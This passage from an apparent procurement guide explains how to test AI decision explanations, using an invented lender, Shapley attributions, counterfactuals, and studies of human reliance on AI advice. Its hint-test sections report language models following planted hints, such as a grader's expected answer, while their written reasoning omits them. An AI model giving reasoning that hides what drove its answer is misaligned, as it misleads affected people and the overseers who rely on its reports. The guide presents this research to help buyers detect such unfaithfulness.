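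In a weighted sum, the order makes no difference, and the formula simplifies to weight × (applicant's value − average value). Another applicant to the invented lender earns €30,000, has missed one payment and has lived at his address for two years. He scores 1.5 − 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.1, compared with the 2.0 he needs and the average applicant's 2.8.

| Input | Applicant | Average | Weight | Attribution |
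|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (€10,000s) | 3 | 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.25 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Years at address | 2 | 5 | 0.2 | −0.6 |

The attributions sum to −1.7, which is the distance from 2.8 down to 1.1.

Averaging over orders matters when inputs interact. Suppose the lender subtracts a further 0.6 from the score of anyone who has both a missed payment and less than three years at the address. The applicant is compared with someone who earns €40,000, has no missed payments and has stayed five years. If the missed payment is counted before the address, it lowers the score by 0.8. If it is counted after, it also triggers the extra penalty and lowers the score by 1.4. Its Shapley value is the average, −1.1. Similarly, the address gets −0.9, and income stays at −0.5. Splitting the penalty equally is a convention, since the lender's formula doesn't specify how much of it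 to attribute to each input.

### Choosing the baseline

The baseline is a decision too, and it can determine which reason comes first. Here is the same applicant under the original formula, measured against the average and against two imaginary people who would just be approved:

| Compared with | Baseline score | Income | Missed payment | Years at address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | 2.8 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
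| €32,000, no missed payment, two years | 2.0 | −0.1 | −0.8 | 0 |
| €48,000, one missed payment, two years | 2.0 | −0.9 | 0 | 0 |

All three rows are arithmetically correct. A lender that would rather not discuss missed payments could pick the last one.

In more realistic models, changing the comparison group can also change the explanation, even when the applicant and the model stay the same. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated an applicant who had a recent serious payment default and was using 53% of the available revolving credit. Compared with a broad sample of people who narrowly passed, the default was the largest reason for the applicant's low score. Compared with people who passed despite more similar payment histories, the largest reason was credit use.

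In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), who worked at the bank Wells Fargo, describe the baselines a lender can compare a refused applicant with. Lenders commonly use someone near the top of every scale, but the researchers consider a typical value such as the median more reasonable. The lender can also use the nearest point at which it would have approved this applicant, or the nearest one he could reach by changing only certain inputs. For a refusal, a baseline near the threshold makes more sense than the average of all applicants, because the applicant wants to know why he fell short of approval, not how he differs from the average. The contract should fix the baseline in advance, and the explanation should state it.

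Correlated inputs are also a problem because the usual shortcut draws the missing inputs independently of the known ones. It may score an impossible applicant, such as a 19-year-old who has lived at one address for 30 years. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) shows that accounting for strong correlations can change the attributions greatly. Two honest providers can therefore give different reasons for the same refusal by the same model.

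Computation can be slow as well. An exact calculation that compares someone with a single reference person requires a score for every mixture of the two people's values. Three inputs give eight mixtures, and 20 give more than a million. Approximations score only a sample of them. In one of the tests by Eisenberg and colleagues, a general-purpose version of SHAP took about 54 seconds per case. At that rate, 100,000 applications would take one machine two months, though faster versions exist for some kinds of model, including trees.

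### Searching for a change that reverses the decision

The attributions don't show the applicant what would have got him the loan, because removing the largest listed reason does not necessarily change the result. The missed payment ties for the largest attribution, but clearing it alone raises his score only to 1.9, which is still a refusal. Income has the smallest attribution, yet raising it to €48,000 brings his score to exactly 2.0, which is enough for approval.

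Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, give a sharper example. A system has three yes-or-no inputs and computes A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃, where yes counts as 1, and it acts if the total is at least 1. When all three inputs are yes, the total is 22 and the Shapley values are 6, 6 and 10. The third input ranks highest but can never affect the decision, because it adds to the total only when another input is yes, and that input already brings the total to at least 1.

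In one approach, a counterfactual explanation is a set of inputs that reverses the decision if all of them are changed but not if only some are. To find such sets, the procedure changes inputs in a copy of the case and re-runs the system. It first tries the changes that move the score most per unit of cost, adds inputs until the decision flips, and then removes any that are unnecessary. An input that the person can't change, such as age, gets an infinite cost.

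For the invented lender's applicant, the search has these results to choose from:

| Change | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment cleared | 1.9 | Refused |
| Missed payment cleared, six more months at the address | 2.0 | Approved |
| Missed payment cleared, income of €32,000 | 2.0 | Approved |
| Income of €48,000 | 2.0 | Approved |
| Four and a half more years at the address | 2.0 | Approved |

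If the missed payment is an error, the second row is the best advice, because he can have the entry corrected and apply again in six months. A program that tests one input at a time would never find that option, and would instead recommend a 60% pay rise or waiting several years.

If the applicant really did miss the payment, he can't undo it, and the suggestion depends on how much of a burden the other changes are for him. Say the search rates the burden of waiting a year as 1 and of earning an extra €10,000 as 5. Waiting then gains 0.2 points per unit of burden and income gains 0.1, so the program suggests waiting. For someone about to finish professional training, the extra €10,000 might rate only 2. Income would then gain 0.25 points per unit, and the program would suggest raising income instead. Rudin's main objection to relying on counterfactuals is that the lender doesn't know these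 burdens and the applicant may misjudge them too. Listing two or three different routes partly answers this objection.

The search needs rules that the formula doesn't contain to keep its proposals feasible. It must not propose a quarter of a missed payment, because missed payments are counted in whole numbers. It must also keep linked inputs consistent. A credit card's percentage used is calculated from its balance and limit, so a program that lowers the percentage without changing either of them describes an account that can't exist. Somebody who knows the business has to write these rules, and the buyer should ask to see them.

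### When a language model decides

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a large language model. The model receives the application form, bank statements and a covering letter, and returns "refuse" followed by a paragraph of reasons. That paragraph will probably read better than anything in the tables above, but it is further output from the same system and isn't derived from the calculation that led to "refuse". The buyer therefore has to test whether the stated reasons match what drove the decision.

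A buyer can require a system to write its reasons before its verdict. A language model writes one piece of text at a time, and each piece depends on what came before, so reasons written after the verdict can't have contributed to it. Writing them first lets them influence the verdict, although something else in the file may have shaped both.

Attribution becomes harder because there is no fixed list of inputs. A file may run to thousands of words, and a single word can change the meaning of a page. The provider can treat each document or field as one input and measure what happens when it is missing, but then it has to decide what "missing" means. A file without a bank statement looks suspicious to a lender, so removing the statement is not a neutral change.

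Counterfactuals carry over better, since they only require someone to edit the file and run the system again. If the system can answer differently each time, each version of the file needs many runs. If it refuses the applicant in 19 runs out of 20 with the missed payment on file and in 18 out of 20 without it, then the missed payment made little difference, even if the written explanation cites it. The editor also has to remove every mention of the missed payment, including any apology for it in the covering letter as well as the entry in the credit report.

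A safer design uses the language model only to extract income, missed payments and years at the address from the documents, and lets the three-term formula decide. The explanation is then exact, and the remaining risk is a misread figure, which the applicant can spot if the notice lists the inputs. The lender loses any other information the model might have gathered from the letter, but it can measure that loss with the same comparison it would require for any other black box. A language model can also draft the notice from reasons computed by another program, provided something checks the figures in the draft against the calculation.

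### Matching the method to the reader and the system

| System | Affected person | Caseworker | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, additive model or short list of rules | Her inputs and two or three feasible changes, computed from the model | Contribution of each input and distance from the threshold | The model itself |
| Boosted trees or neural network on tabular data | Feasible changes, each confirmed by re-running the model | Shapley values against a stated reference near the threshold, together with the feasible changes | Access to run the model, the baseline data, and the accuracy of the best interpretable alternative |
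| Neural network on images | The finding in plain words and the reasons of the professional who reviewed it | Comparisons with stored examples if the network uses them; otherwise a heat map, only to spot irrelevant areas | Access to run altered images, and accuracy results for relevant groups of cases |
| Language model that decides | The facts it was given and changes confirmed over repeated runs | The written reasons, as leads to check against the file | Complete input, instructions, model version and settings, with access to repeat the runs |
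| Language model that reads, formula that decides | As for a weighted sum, with the source of each figure | The extracted figures beside the original documents | The formula and a sample of extractions to check |

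## Testing whether an explanation matches what the system did

Suppose the invented lender's formula also subtracts 0.5 from the score of anyone in certain postcode areas. An applicant in one of these areas earns €40,000, has no missed payments and has lived at her address for two years. Her score is 2.0 + 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.9, so the system refuses her. The lender writes that one more year at the address would have been enough. This is true, but she cannot tell from the letter that she would also have got the loan with a different postcode.

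Sun (2026) warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that a persuasive explanation can still be unfaithful. A reader can judge from the text alone whether an explanation is persuasive, but an assessor has to run the system to judge whether it is faithful.

### Changing the inputs

The simplest test is to copy a case, change one input and run the system again. For the applicant above, it gives these results:

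| Change in the copy | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | Refused |
| Three years at the address instead of two | 2.1 | Approved |
| Postcode outside the penalised areas | 2.4 | Approved |

An assessor who changed only the input named in the letter would pass the explanation, because the extra year does reverse the decision. Only the last row reveals the omission. The assessor should therefore vary every input the system receives, including any that the provider describes as unused.

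To test feature attributions, the assessor replaces several inputs in turn, from the largest attribution down, and records the score after each step. If the ranking is accurate, the score should change faster than when the assessor replaces inputs in random order.

Replacing an input with realistic values from other applicants works better than deleting it, because missing information, such as a bank statement removed from a file, can itself affect the decision. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes an alternative that takes more computation, remove-and-retrain, in which the assessor retrains the model with and without the inputs that the explanation ranks highest. But few buyers can retrain a provider's model, and the retrained model is not the one that refused the applicant.

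An unchanged decision doesn't prove that an input was irrelevant. The applicant's score rose from 1.1 to 1.9, which was not enough to change the decision. The assessor should therefore record scores as well as decisions, and test some changes in pairs.

### Repeating the explanation

Some attribution methods sample at random, so they can rank the inputs differently when they explain the same case twice. If the top reason changes between runs, the reason given in the applicant's letter depends partly on chance. The provider can usually fix this by taking more samples.

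The assessor should also compare explanations for near-identical cases. If an applicant's income rises by €10 and the main reason for refusal switches from income to missed payments, something is probably wrong with the explanation, unless the model has a real threshold at that point. For example, a lender might penalise missed payments more heavily for people with less than three years at their address, and then the explanation ought to change at three years. The assessor can check for a threshold by seeing whether the score jumped as well.

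Stability is necessary but proves little. A program that blamed every refusal on income would be perfectly stable.

### Comparing methods

Data scientists often run several attribution methods on the same decision. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal according to one explanation and against it according to another.

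The researchers turned such complaints into six measures. Suppose two methods explain the same refusal like this:

| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missed payments (lowered the score) | Missed payments (lowered) |
| 2 | Income (lowered) | Years at address (lowered) |
| 3 | Years at address (raised) | Credit use (lowered) |
| 4 | Credit use (lowered) | Income (lowered) |
| 5 | Number of accounts (raised) | Number of accounts (raised) |

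The first four measures below look only at the top inputs, here the top three. The last two compare the whole lists.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Top inputs that appear in both lists | 0.67 |
| Rank agreement | Top inputs in the same position in both | 0.33 |
| Sign agreement | Top inputs in both with the same direction | 0.33 |
| Signed rank agreement | Top inputs with the same position and direction | 0.33 |
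| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two orderings, from −1 to 1 | 0.70 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of inputs in the same order in both | 0.80 |

A provider could report the 0.80 as good agreement, even though the two methods give opposite results on whether the applicant's time at her address helped or hurt her. Sign agreement is the measure to ask for when explanations go to applicants.

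Krishna and colleagues applied six popular explanation methods to models for tables, text and images. For a neural network trained on criminal defendants' data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on several cases, meaning that they tended to rank the inputs in opposite orders. Disagreement was generally worse on a credit dataset with 20 inputs than on the defendants' data, which had seven. On news texts, rank agreement was mostly below 0.1. On images, two methods agreed closely when both worked with large patches (a rank correlation of 0.90), while two others that worked with single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

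These figures overstate how often a method is wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that disagreement is informative only if the methods explain the same output, use the same baseline and fill in missing inputs the same way. Most reported disagreements don't meet this condition, so the methods were computing different things. The choice of baseline alone can make an input appear irrelevant, as the lender's examples showed and *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) confirms for neural networks. An assessor should match these settings across methods before drawing any conclusion.

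Agreement between explanation methods is weak evidence that an explanation matches what the system did, because closely related methods can make the same mistake. In 86% of responses to a survey by Krishna and colleagues, practitioners either settled disagreements between methods by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to settle them. A contract should name the method in advance so that the provider can't pick whichever explanation suits it.

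### Planting a known cause

For a complex model, nobody has a list of true reasons to compare an explanation with, but the assessor can create cases where the true reason is known. The provider adds a rule, such as a penalty for certain postcodes, to a test copy of the system. The assessor then collects cases that the rule changes from approval to refusal and counts how many of the explanations name the postcode. If 41 out of 50 do, the explanation method found the planted cause 82% of the time.

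The test needs a control, because a method that mentioned postcode in every explanation would score 100%. The assessor also has to count how often the method names postcode when the rule is absent. Good results on both measures are only a minimum, since a rule added by hand is probably easier to detect than a pattern the model has learned from data.

Providers can also make explanations that hide a decision's real basis, which is a good reason for the assessor to choose the planted cause and the test cases.

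### Hint tests for language models

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text may not explain how the model reached its answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that 16 of 42 recent medical AI papers that used such reasoning presented it as a way to make the model interpretable.

Researchers test this with a version of the planted cause. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, they conclude that the hint influenced it and check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. The result is a simple fraction:

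faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced answers

Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they showed that models could be swayed by suggestions, such as an answer attributed to an expert, without ever mentioning them in their reasoning. Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* used six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so length and detail don't show that an explanation is faithful.

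Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are publicly available. Out of 35,856 runs with a hint, the hint changed the answer in 10,276, and the reasoning acknowledged it in 69.7% of those. The models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear link to size. The kind of hint made a large difference:

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
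| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The two hints that the models acknowledged least are the ones most like the contents of a real case file. A benefits file may well contain the system's own earlier decision or a doctor's opinion without anyone planting it there, and an applicant would want to know if either had determined the decision.

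DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% for faithfulness in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's, but Young's hints were more explicit, the two studies judged the reasoning differently, and the model may have changed between the tests. The choice of judge alone can change the result. In a companion paper, Young (2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 reasoning samples and argued that faithfulness is not an objective property of a model. For the professor hint, one classifier found an acknowledgment 53.9% of the time, while another that started with keywords found one 97.3% of the time. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh of 12 models with the former and first with the latter. A faithfulness rate therefore means little unless the provider also reports who or what judged the reasoning.

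The result also depends on which text the judge reads, because a model's working is often separate from the answer shown to the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 answers that were influenced by a hint. The hint was acknowledged only in the working in 55.4% of cases, and nowhere in 11.8%. An applicant who received only the final answer would have learned of the hint in about a third of cases.

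### Results on newer models

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested 11 leading models in December 2025 and found that they mentioned hints unprompted in 20.7% of trials. This rate is not comparable with those above, because it includes trials in which the model ignored the hint and so had less reason to mention it. Deployers can't fix unfaithful explanations by adding "be transparent" to the instructions. Telling the models that their reasoning was being monitored barely changed the rate, which rose to 21.8%. Ordering them to report any hints raised it to 100%, but they also reported hints in 68.2% of control trials that contained none, and their accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points.

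Anthropic had stopped relying on hint tests for its recent models, saying they rarely followed hints any more. In 2026 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reran the test on 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and found that all still followed hints. Newer Claude models did so less than older ones. The GPT-5.6 models were among the most likely to follow an incorrect hint and rarely mentioned it, whereas the earlier GPT-5 had been fairly faithful. An automated research system ran these experiments, and the person in charge estimated a chance of around 85% that all the basic conclusions are accurate.

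In the rerun, all 30 models were more open about hints that pointed to a wrong answer than about hints that pointed to the right one, typically by 34 percentage points. Tests that use only wrong hints may therefore overstate how open a system is. Many newer models also show outsiders only a summary of their reasoning, so if the summary doesn't mention the hint, an assessor can't tell whether the original reasoning did.

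In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) used conditions closer to how a deployed system receives information. They gave 15 models clues to a user's preferences, such as political ones, and checked whether the models' reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 stated it less often when the clue came through a software tool than when it was in the user's message, and less often when they had to infer the preference from raw e-mails or notes than when a summary stated it. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. A lender that tests its system only by typing hints into the instructions could miss cases where the system tailors its answer to retrieved bank statements and letters without saying so.

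Gema and colleagues also calculate how often hidden influence occurs overall:

unverbalised adoption = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those that say so)

If a system follows a cue in 50% of cases and its explanations mention the cue in 40% of those, the cue has a hidden influence in 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of all cases. If another system follows the cue in 5% of cases and its explanations never mention it, its faithfulness rate is zero, but the hidden influence affects only 5% of all cases. A buyer needs both the faithfulness rate and the share of all cases with hidden influence, because a system can reduce that share either by explaining its decisions better or by ignoring cues it shouldn't use.

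### When the model needs its written reasoning

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning can omit a hint and still be true, though incomplete. They took reasoning that had failed the hint test and replaced it with three dots. In some settings this changed up to 60% of the answers, so those answers had depended on the text. When they gave one small model 16 attempts, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor hint rose to almost 90%, but extra attempts hardly helped with two other kinds of hint.

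This is a fair objection to calling such reasoning worthless, but it doesn't help the applicant. She gets one letter, and she can't contest the deciding factor if it isn't in there.

Another reply comes from *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) by METR, which evaluates AI models. METR noted that the hints it copied from Anthropic's test were so simple that a model could use them without writing anything down. It gave models maths problems that were too hard for them, and clues that took some working out. METR counted a model's reasoning as faithful if it mentioned the clue or showed the main steps. By that standard, only three of the 21,272 runs where models needed written reasoning to use the clue were plausibly unfaithful. Under a stricter rule that the model must mention the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. Still, an automatic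 detector that read the reasoning caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue, and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that didn't.

In 2026, Dhoot found a similar pattern in 11 newer models. They followed simple hints without saying so 3 to 38 percentage points more often than chance would explain. For hints that required a calculation, the excess was at most 5 points. Most of the models had to write out their work to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. The need to write out calculations may therefore offer less protection against unreported hint use as models improve.

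Many influences on high-stakes decisions probably resemble the simple hints. A model can react to a foreign-sounding name or a caseworker's remark that the applicant "seemed evasive" without writing out any calculation. METR's detector also had an advantage that a loan officer lacks. An answer to a hard maths problem looks suspicious without a proper derivation, whereas a few sensible sentences can justify almost any refusal. Written reasoning is more trustworthy when the decision depends on long working, such as adding up months of income under complicated benefit rules, and a reviewer can check that working line by line.

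### What to require

A contract clause could read:

> The buyer will choose a cause, such as a postcode rule or a remark in the file, and plant it in test cases. In at least 300 cases where the planted cause changes the decision, the explanation the affected person would receive must mention that cause at least 95% of the time. In 300 similar cases without the cause, the explanation may mention it no more than 5% of the time. The provider will report both rates, how often the planted cause changed the decision, and who or what judged the explanations. The provider will repeat the test before releasing any change to the model, its instructions or the explanation method. If the new version fails, the buyer may keep the previous one.

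The number of cases needed depends on the acceptable margin of error. For a measured rate of 95%, the margin is about 2.5 percentage points with 300 cases and 6 points with 50. If the planted cause changes only one decision in four, the assessor needs to run 1,200 cases to get 300 in which the decision changed. A remark in the file can serve as the planted cause only if the system reads free text.

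The 95% mark is a judgement, because no study has established what rate protects people well enough. For an interpretable model, the mark should be 100%, since the provider can compute the explanation from the formula and any miss is a programming error. For a language model's own account of its reasons, 95% is demanding. None of Young's 12 models reached it under the stricter judge, though three did under the more lenient method. A provider whose system fails can still send applicants changes that it has confirmed by re-running the system, and leave the model's account out of the letter.

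Repeating the test matters because an update can raise or lower the rate. In Young's results, the newer DeepSeek model scored 15 points higher than DeepSeek-R1, while Redwood Research found a downward trend from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6. If the provider rents its language model from another company, that company may replace the model without telling anyone. The contract should fix the model version and require notice before it changes, so the buyer has time to run the test again.

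## Testing whether explanations improve people's decisions

An explanation can name the true cause of a decision without helping anyone notice that the decision is wrong. Suppose the invented lender has loan officers review its refusals before they go out. An officer sees a refusal with the explanation "main reason: one missed payment". The explanation is faithful, because the application did fail over the missed payment. But if that payment belongs to a stranger with the same name, the officer still has to think to check it, and a sensible-looking reason may make her less inclined to do so.

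The lender can test this on files for which it knows the right decision. It splits the officers at random into three groups. One group decides without the system, one sees the system's answer, and one sees the answer with the explanation. Only comparing the last two groups shows how the explanation affects the officers' decisions.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes a test with all three conditions, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans first alone, then with an AI's answer, and then with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the answer and to 88.5% with the heat map, but the second increase was not statistically significant. A vendor who left out the middle condition could advertise that explainable AI had improved accuracy by six points, even though the answer alone accounted for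 5.2 of them.

In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) pooled 33 studies and found the same pattern. People given an AI's answer and an explanation outperformed unaided people by 0.52 standard deviations, but outperformed people given only the answer by just 0.09. If individual accuracy has a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points, as in the used-car experiment below, 0.09 standard deviations is about one percentage point. Even this may overstate the benefit, which was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias and 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in those with a low risk. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

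### Scoring right and wrong advice separately

Average accuracy can improve even if people get no better at spotting errors. For yes-or-no decisions,

accuracy = a × F + (1 − a) × R

where a is the share of cases in which the AI is right, F is the share of right advice that people follow, and R is the share of wrong advice that they reject. If a = 0.75 and people simply become one percentage point more likely to follow any advice, F rises by one point, R falls by one point, and accuracy rises by half a point.

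*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars judged asking prices. Each participant saw 16 listings with advice from GPT-5.1, and half also saw a written explanation. The researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time.

| | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Accuracy |
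|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 69.9% | 40.0% | 62.4% |
| Answer and explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% | 65.4% |

The explanations raised accuracy by about three points because people accepted more advice and most of it was right. People also rejected wrong advice slightly less often, which could be chance, but there was no sign of an improvement. Someone who followed every recommendation without looking at the cars would have scored 75%, well above either group.

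The formula also shows why the buyer of a system shouldn't assume that accuracy measured in an experiment will hold in live use. The hypothetical lender's system is right 98% of the time. If its officers behaved like the car buyers who received explanations, then in 100,000 cases they would correct about 750 errors and overturn nearly 25,000 good decisions. Trained officers would presumably do better, but the lender has to measure F and R to know.

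Even F and R leave something out, since a person who follows right advice may have known the answer anyway. Most researchers therefore ask people to decide once before they see the advice and again afterwards. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this two-step design in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. It allows two more precise measures:

- relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer;
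- relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person stuck to the right answer.

Suppose officers correctly want to approve 30 loans that the system wrongly refuses. If they stick to their decision in 18 of these cases when they see only the system's answer, but in 12 when they also see an explanation, the explanation has led them to abandon six more good decisions. The drawback of the two-step design is that deciding first makes people think harder about the case. If officers will see the system's answer as soon as they open a file, the lender should test them that way too.

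### Why ratings are no substitute

Asking staff whether they find explanations helpful is much easier than testing whether explanations improve their decisions. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) did both. In the study, 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or call for more research. People who saw a written explanation rated it more helpful than a bare restatement of the verdict and its certainty (about 3.8 against 3.3 out of 5). But the explanations had no detectable effect on how often people used the AI's verdict, whether the verdict was right or wrong.

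Confidence can mislead as well. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 master's students visual puzzles and revealed the AI's help in stages:

| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| AI's answer and explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The answer improved the students' accuracy but not their confidence, while the explanation raised only their confidence. The sample is small, but researchers relying on a satisfaction survey at the end would have wrongly credited the explanation for the gain in accuracy.

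High trust isn't necessarily a good sign either. In the fact-checking experiment, people who trusted the AI more tended to follow it more and to use the underlying evidence less. Low trust doesn't protect against overreliance, because people also follow a system to save time or reduce their workload. A caseworker with forty seconds per file, for example, may deeply distrust the system and still confirm what it proposes. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as a matter of behaviour rather than feeling.

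### Explanations that make wrong advice more convincing

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the tone of an explanation affects people's decisions. The 320 participants predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone's income was above a threshold. They saw GPT-4o's prediction alone or with an explanation that was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four versions, although participants learned after each decision whether they had been right.

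People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none. The increase was of borderline significance for mildly persuasive explanations, and extremely persuasive ones had less effect, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. In an exploratory analysis, much of the additional reliance was on wrong predictions. A provider therefore can't prevent overreliance just by removing persuasive language from its explanations, since neutral ones also increased reliance.

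More detail can have the same effect. In the used-car experiment, some participants also saw the AI's separate assessments of the photographs and the technical specifications. They followed correct advice more often than the other participants (74.7% against 69.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.8% against 41.9%). They took agreement between the two assessments as a sign that the advice was correct, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement did not indicate correctness. They did not use conflict between the assessments as a warning.

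Biased AI advice can also mislead professionals. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested clinicians from hospitals in 13 US states on written patient cases, some with advice from AI models that the researchers had deliberately biased. They randomly assigned the clinicians to see the AI's predictions with or without image-based explanations. Ordinary predictions with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4%. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3%, and explanations did not offset the harm.

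These explanations did reveal the fault. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who understood the image could have concluded that the model was using the wrong information. The result suggests that an explanation that passes the tests for faithfulness may not work as a safeguard.

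Training physicians to use AI doesn't remove the risk. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course. They could consult ChatGPT on six fictitious cases, and those whose version contained planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

### When explanations helped

The clearest success comes from another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, using logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They divided 80 students into four groups and chose questions on which the AI was right 60% of the time. Students "corrected wrong advice" if they rejected the AI's wrong answer and found the right one.

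| What students saw | Followed right advice | Corrected wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and the AI's probabilities for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the AI's own explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who saw the AI's explanation followed more good advice and corrected more bad advice. They were the only group to outperform the AI, though they still left more than half of its errors uncorrected. In a test on visual puzzles with a different group of 100 students, AI-written explanations gave no significant gain over the answer alone.

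One likely reason is that explanations of logic questions are easier to check. A student can check an argument about a logic question using only what is on the page, but has to translate a verbal explanation of a visual puzzle back into shapes. Cohen and colleagues suggest this difference in format as a possible cause, but the AI models and the quality of the explanations also differed. Mishra and colleagues, summarising earlier research, note that whether people can verify a claim themselves predicts their reliance better than whether they get an explanation.

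Easy access to evidence makes people check more. In earlier studies that put the evidence behind external links, only 10% to 28% of people clicked. Warren and colleagues put two short documents one click away on the same screen, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. But a written explanation partly replaced this checking. Of the people without one, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those who had one. Everyone had access to the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much that access reduced overreliance.

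The loan officer could check an explanation easily if it showed the source beside each reason. "Payment history lowered the score by 0.8" gives her nothing to check. If the explanation also included "One missed payment in May, reported by Nordtel for a customer born in 1961", she could compare it with the applicant's birth year, 1988, and see in seconds that the missed payment was someone else's.

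An explanation can also help by giving people information they lack. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments on this basis. Explanations reliably improved people's ability to detect deceptive texts. They did little to help people judge whether a text was positive or negative, because they contained hardly any new information for them. Deception is hard to detect without help. In one dataset of hotel reviews covered by *Beyond AI advice* (2026), unaided people were right only 51.1% of the time.

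When people have useful knowledge, it may be better not to show them the AI's advice. *Beyond AI advice* compared explained advice with a procedure that collects the person's and the AI's judgments independently and combines them. The independent procedure was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons. Among expert dermatologists, adding explanations to AI advice did not improve accuracy, while combining independent judgments raised it by three percentage points. The procedure did worse on the hotel reviews, where the human judgments were close to guesses.

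Other measures change how people engage with advice. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept an answer, and second opinions among the methods that improved reliance. These methods take extra effort, and a deployer that sets tight targets per file will probably lose the benefit. Warnings about particular cases also look promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians ChatGPT recommendations, half of which contained serious planted errors. Some physicians also saw the chatbot's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored significantly higher, but because its members saw both, the study can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general accuracy.

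### Planning a test with enough wrong answers

A buyer can't rely on published averages because 20 of the 22 experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices, often on tasks unrelated to their work. The buyer should test its own staff instead. The main difficulty is getting enough cases in which the system is wrong.

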